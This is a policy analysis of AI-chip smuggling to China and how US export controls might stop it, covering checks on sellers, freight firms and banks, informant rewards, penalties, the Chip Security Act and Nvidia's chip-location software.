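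Brokers can adapt by using front companies in the United States or moving to other countries. The rule exempts recipients with an American headquarters, so a front company in Texas becomes more valuable. William was already helping clients set up companies in Australia in 2024, and the Keelung order came from Taiwan, which is not among the five countries.

Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade bought their hardware inside the United States, where they needed no licence. Requiring sellers to report large domestic resales would burden businesses less than requiring licences for them. A report on Hao Global's first 60 baseboards would have given BIS a declared American user to contact months before agents detained the second order.

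#### Checks on the customer's customer

Sellers can ask who will run the hardware and who is paying for it, then contact those companies directly. Under BIS guidance, a company that sees a warning sign must ask further questions, and it may not discourage customers from telling its sales staff about the intended use. Sellers could check more thoroughly by searching specialised databases of company filings for links to restricted buyers.

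Lenovo might have learned the most by asking where Hao Global's deposit came from. The answer might have led it to Fortune Global in Hong Kong, although Hsu could have lied about this too.

Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as moderately effective. They take place before a sale and cannot show where the hardware goes afterwards. They also depend on honest staff, and prosecutors in the Super Micro and Keelung cases say that staff were dishonest. Independent audits of the checks could help if the auditors spoke directly to landlords and end users. Compliance staff also need the power to stop an order that a senior salesman wants.

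#### What freight firms see

The company that moves a server may notice things its maker cannot. In the Super Micro case, a freight firm took servers out of the maker's boxes, and in the Earthmade case, two shipping companies paid for the goods. US export rules already prohibit anyone from transporting or forwarding controlled goods if they know a violation has happened or is about to happen.

A duty to report specific requests would be easier to enforce, because prosecutors would not have to prove what the firm knew about China. Reportable requests could include replacing a maker's packaging with plain boxes, covering labels and changing the description of AI servers. Some reports would concern legal shipments, since honest firms also have reasons to repack goods. The duty would also do little against a firm that is part of the scheme or beyond the reach of American courts.

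### Banks, informants and penalties

The prohibition that covers freight firms also applies to anyone who finances a sale while knowing of a violation. In November 2023 BIS and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, asked banks to mark reports about export evasion with a common keyword so that investigators could find them among the millions banks file each year. In its October 2024 guidance, BIS advised banks to check customers against its lists and review their past payments for warning signs. It expected banks to screen payments for export violations in real time only when certain listed parties were involved.

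A bank could have noticed Hsu's two matching transfers of $1.5 million, but it would not have seen the servers. Its report would be much more useful if BIS compared it with export records for the same company.

U.S. financial reporting rules largely don't cover escrow inside China. If a buyer in Shanghai leaves yuan with a Chinese agent for a vendor in Shenzhen, no American bank handles the money and no bank involved has to report to FinCEN. The sale is legal in China, so Chinese police have little reason to help. Washington could sanction a Chinese bank, but that would be an extreme response to a $3 million deposit, and the vendor could use another bank.

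American investigators have a better chance when the money leaves China. Server makers usually want to be paid in dollars, and dollar transfers normally pass through banks in the United States, as they did in the Super Micro case. A supplier outside the United States that accepts another currency could avoid even this check.

#### Rewards for informants

Tips helped investigators in at least two of the American cases, those involving the Thai orders and Hao Global. Large schemes also create more potential informants, because thousands of dummy servers require suppliers and warehouse workers. Any of these people may report the scheme for a reward, even if they fear the smugglers.

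The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in April 2025, would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their tips. The programme would cost the government little, apart from staff to sort good tips from bad ones. But a shell company may have no money to pay the fine, so an informant could take a serious risk for nothing. A guaranteed minimum reward would help to address this problem.

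#### Penalties

BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction without having to prove intent. If it caught a quarter of all deals, the detection rate that Epoch AI assumes, and collected the full fine each time, fines would average half the value of a deal. That is more than Mike, the Hong Kong dealer, would earn from his 28 per cent markup.

The fine would not wipe out dealers' margins at 2026 prices. A dealer who bought a B300 server for $550,000 and sold it for $1.5 million would make $950,000 before other expenses. Even if BIS based the fine on the higher price, it would cost the dealer only $750,000 on average, and BIS would probably collect much less from a shell company.

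Prison is a stronger threat to people in the United States, but Steven Chang, charged in the first Super Micro indictment, and Shao, added in December, are both fugitives. Fines work best against established companies, which have assets and a reputation to lose. But if fines are too severe, a server maker that finds a suspicious order may choose not to report it.

### Whether large server deals are easier to stop

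The move from loose chips to servers gives investigators more evidence to find. A courier with six chips leaves little evidence except an airline booking, while a 300-server order involves a supplier, a lease, about 39 tonnes of freight and a payment of around $100 million. One successful check could stop all 2,400 chips in such an order. A small agency can also watch a few dozen large buyers far more easily than thousands of travellers.

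Electricity use is especially hard to fake. The servers bought by the pass-through company in the Super Micro case would have needed about 100 megawatts, which costs about $7 million a month at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A $2.5 billion scheme could have covered that, but the company would also have needed a site with a connection of that size and equipment to draw the power. A meter reading near zero would disprove a buyer's claim that its servers were running.

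But a server deal that gets through does more damage to the controls than a courier trip. A courier would need 400 trips to carry the chips in William's order, and more than 13,000 to carry the roughly 80,000 that the pass-through company bought. Server deals can also leave investigators little time. Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China in about three weeks, and an annual audit would have found them missing long after they were in use.

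Large deals also bring in enough money to fund better deception. The smugglers in the Keelung case allegedly made a profit of $21.2 million on 74 servers, so a $1 million bribe would have cost them less than 5 per cent of it. The buyer in the Super Micro case left plenty of records, but prosecutors say its lease was false and its auditor was friendly.

On balance, the larger deals should be easier to catch, but only if somebody compares records from parties that do not depend on the sale, such as power companies. Most of the failed checks in these cases relied on information from the buyer or the seller's own staff.

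### The Chip Security Act

Congress was close to requiring some of these checks in early December 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. On 8 December it appeared in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on the bill that week. The bill had not become law as of 9 December.

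An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a periodic audit, a formal statement by a reliable company that it still controls the chips, or a check of the chips' location based on signal delay. The department could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The December text may differ.

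A law enacted on those terms in December 2026 would not have to take full effect until December 2027. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. It could also waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and enough foreign chips were available without them.

The June text leaves two gaps that matter for the known cases. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, so Hsu could still have told Lenovo that his baseboards were staying in the country, as he did in 2024. It also does not require a way to disable smuggled chips, so the system could show that a server had disappeared but could not stop the new owner from using it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers, wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the June text rules out using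 the bill to require a "kill switch".

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the March version because its "periodic" inspections need not be random. A smuggler who knows the date can prepare, as William did. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that inspections are only one of several options. The flexibility is useful because audits suit sites with no internet connection, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill. But Commerce could satisfy the June text with written statements alone, which would be a weak defence against the insiders in these cases.

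#### Staff and funding

The Congressional Budget Office expects the law to add little to BIS's workload. Its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), allows for ten more employees and $12 million through 2031. The employees would cost about $2.4 million a year, less than the asking price of a single B300 server in China in late 2026. They would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Their listed duties do not include regular inspections across Southeast Asia, so exporters or private auditors would presumably have to carry those out.

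The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027. This covers the whole agency, so it is not comparable with the $55 million BIS had for enforcement in 2024. Avellar and Grunewald think that even this sum would not fully close the gap between the agency's duties and its resources, partly because its technology is out of date.

#### Nvidia's tools and objections

Nvidia has been developing its own software to estimate where a chip is from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. It was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. Customers choose whether to install it, so it may help an honest data centre operator keep track of equipment, but a smuggler would leave it off. Nvidia could make the software a condition of sale for large orders, as it did with the ban on resale in the Keelung case.

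The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said to him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

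Trade associations also want proof that the technology works on a global scale before the government requires it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can prove that without deploying the technology. Working prototypes already exist for the H100, but they do not show how well the system would withstand smugglers' attempts to defeat it. A trial in Singapore and Malaysia would provide more evidence of that than another laboratory test.

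In August 2025 Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit and would damage trust in American technology. That argument is much weaker against a chip that only answers a timing request, though foreign customers may still not welcome an American company or government checking where their computers are.

### Rented computing and Chinese chips

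If smuggling becomes harder, Chinese companies can rent more computing power abroad. ChinaTalk estimated that they already rented more than twice as much as smugglers had delivered. For training an AI model, a rented server in Malaysia may be as useful as a smuggled one in Shenzhen, so stopping the smuggled one could achieve little.

Supporters of enforcement can reply that rented servers are easier to control. The owner can check who is using them and cut them off, while a smuggled server works for years without anybody's permission. A military laboratory may also be unwilling to send its data to a foreign company. Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. These audits could reveal a large user behind several small accounts.

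This reply depends on actual limits on renting chips. The November 2026 rule sets one at 12 million TPP per data centre operation, but a Chinese company could stay below it by spreading its work across several unrelated providers. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Without such limits, tougher action against smuggling would mainly benefit cloud companies in Southeast Asia.

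The other alternative is Chinese hardware. Huang told Congress that China should be able to buy earlier generations of American technology so that it stays dependent on the United States for chips, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). On this view, every Nvidia chip that does not reach China creates a sale for a Chinese competitor, which can spend the money on a better product. Nvidia opposes tighter controls, and in 2025 it led a successful effort to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill, according to The Business Times.

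Prices in 2026 weaken this argument for the newest chips. Buyers who offer several times the American price for a B300 evidently do not consider Chinese chips an equal substitute. Beijing also promotes its own chipmakers whether or not Nvidia sells in China, as its block on most H200 deliveries suggests. Smuggled chips are an unreliable way to keep China dependent, since Nvidia neither supports them nor controls who gets them.

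Huang's argument is a stronger case for licensed sales of older chips than against enforcement. The H20's return in 2025 drew some buyers away from the gray market. Congress could allow licensed sales like these and still pursue smugglers of the latest hardware. Another measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A third, the Match Act, would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment, making it harder for Chinese manufacturers to fill the gap.
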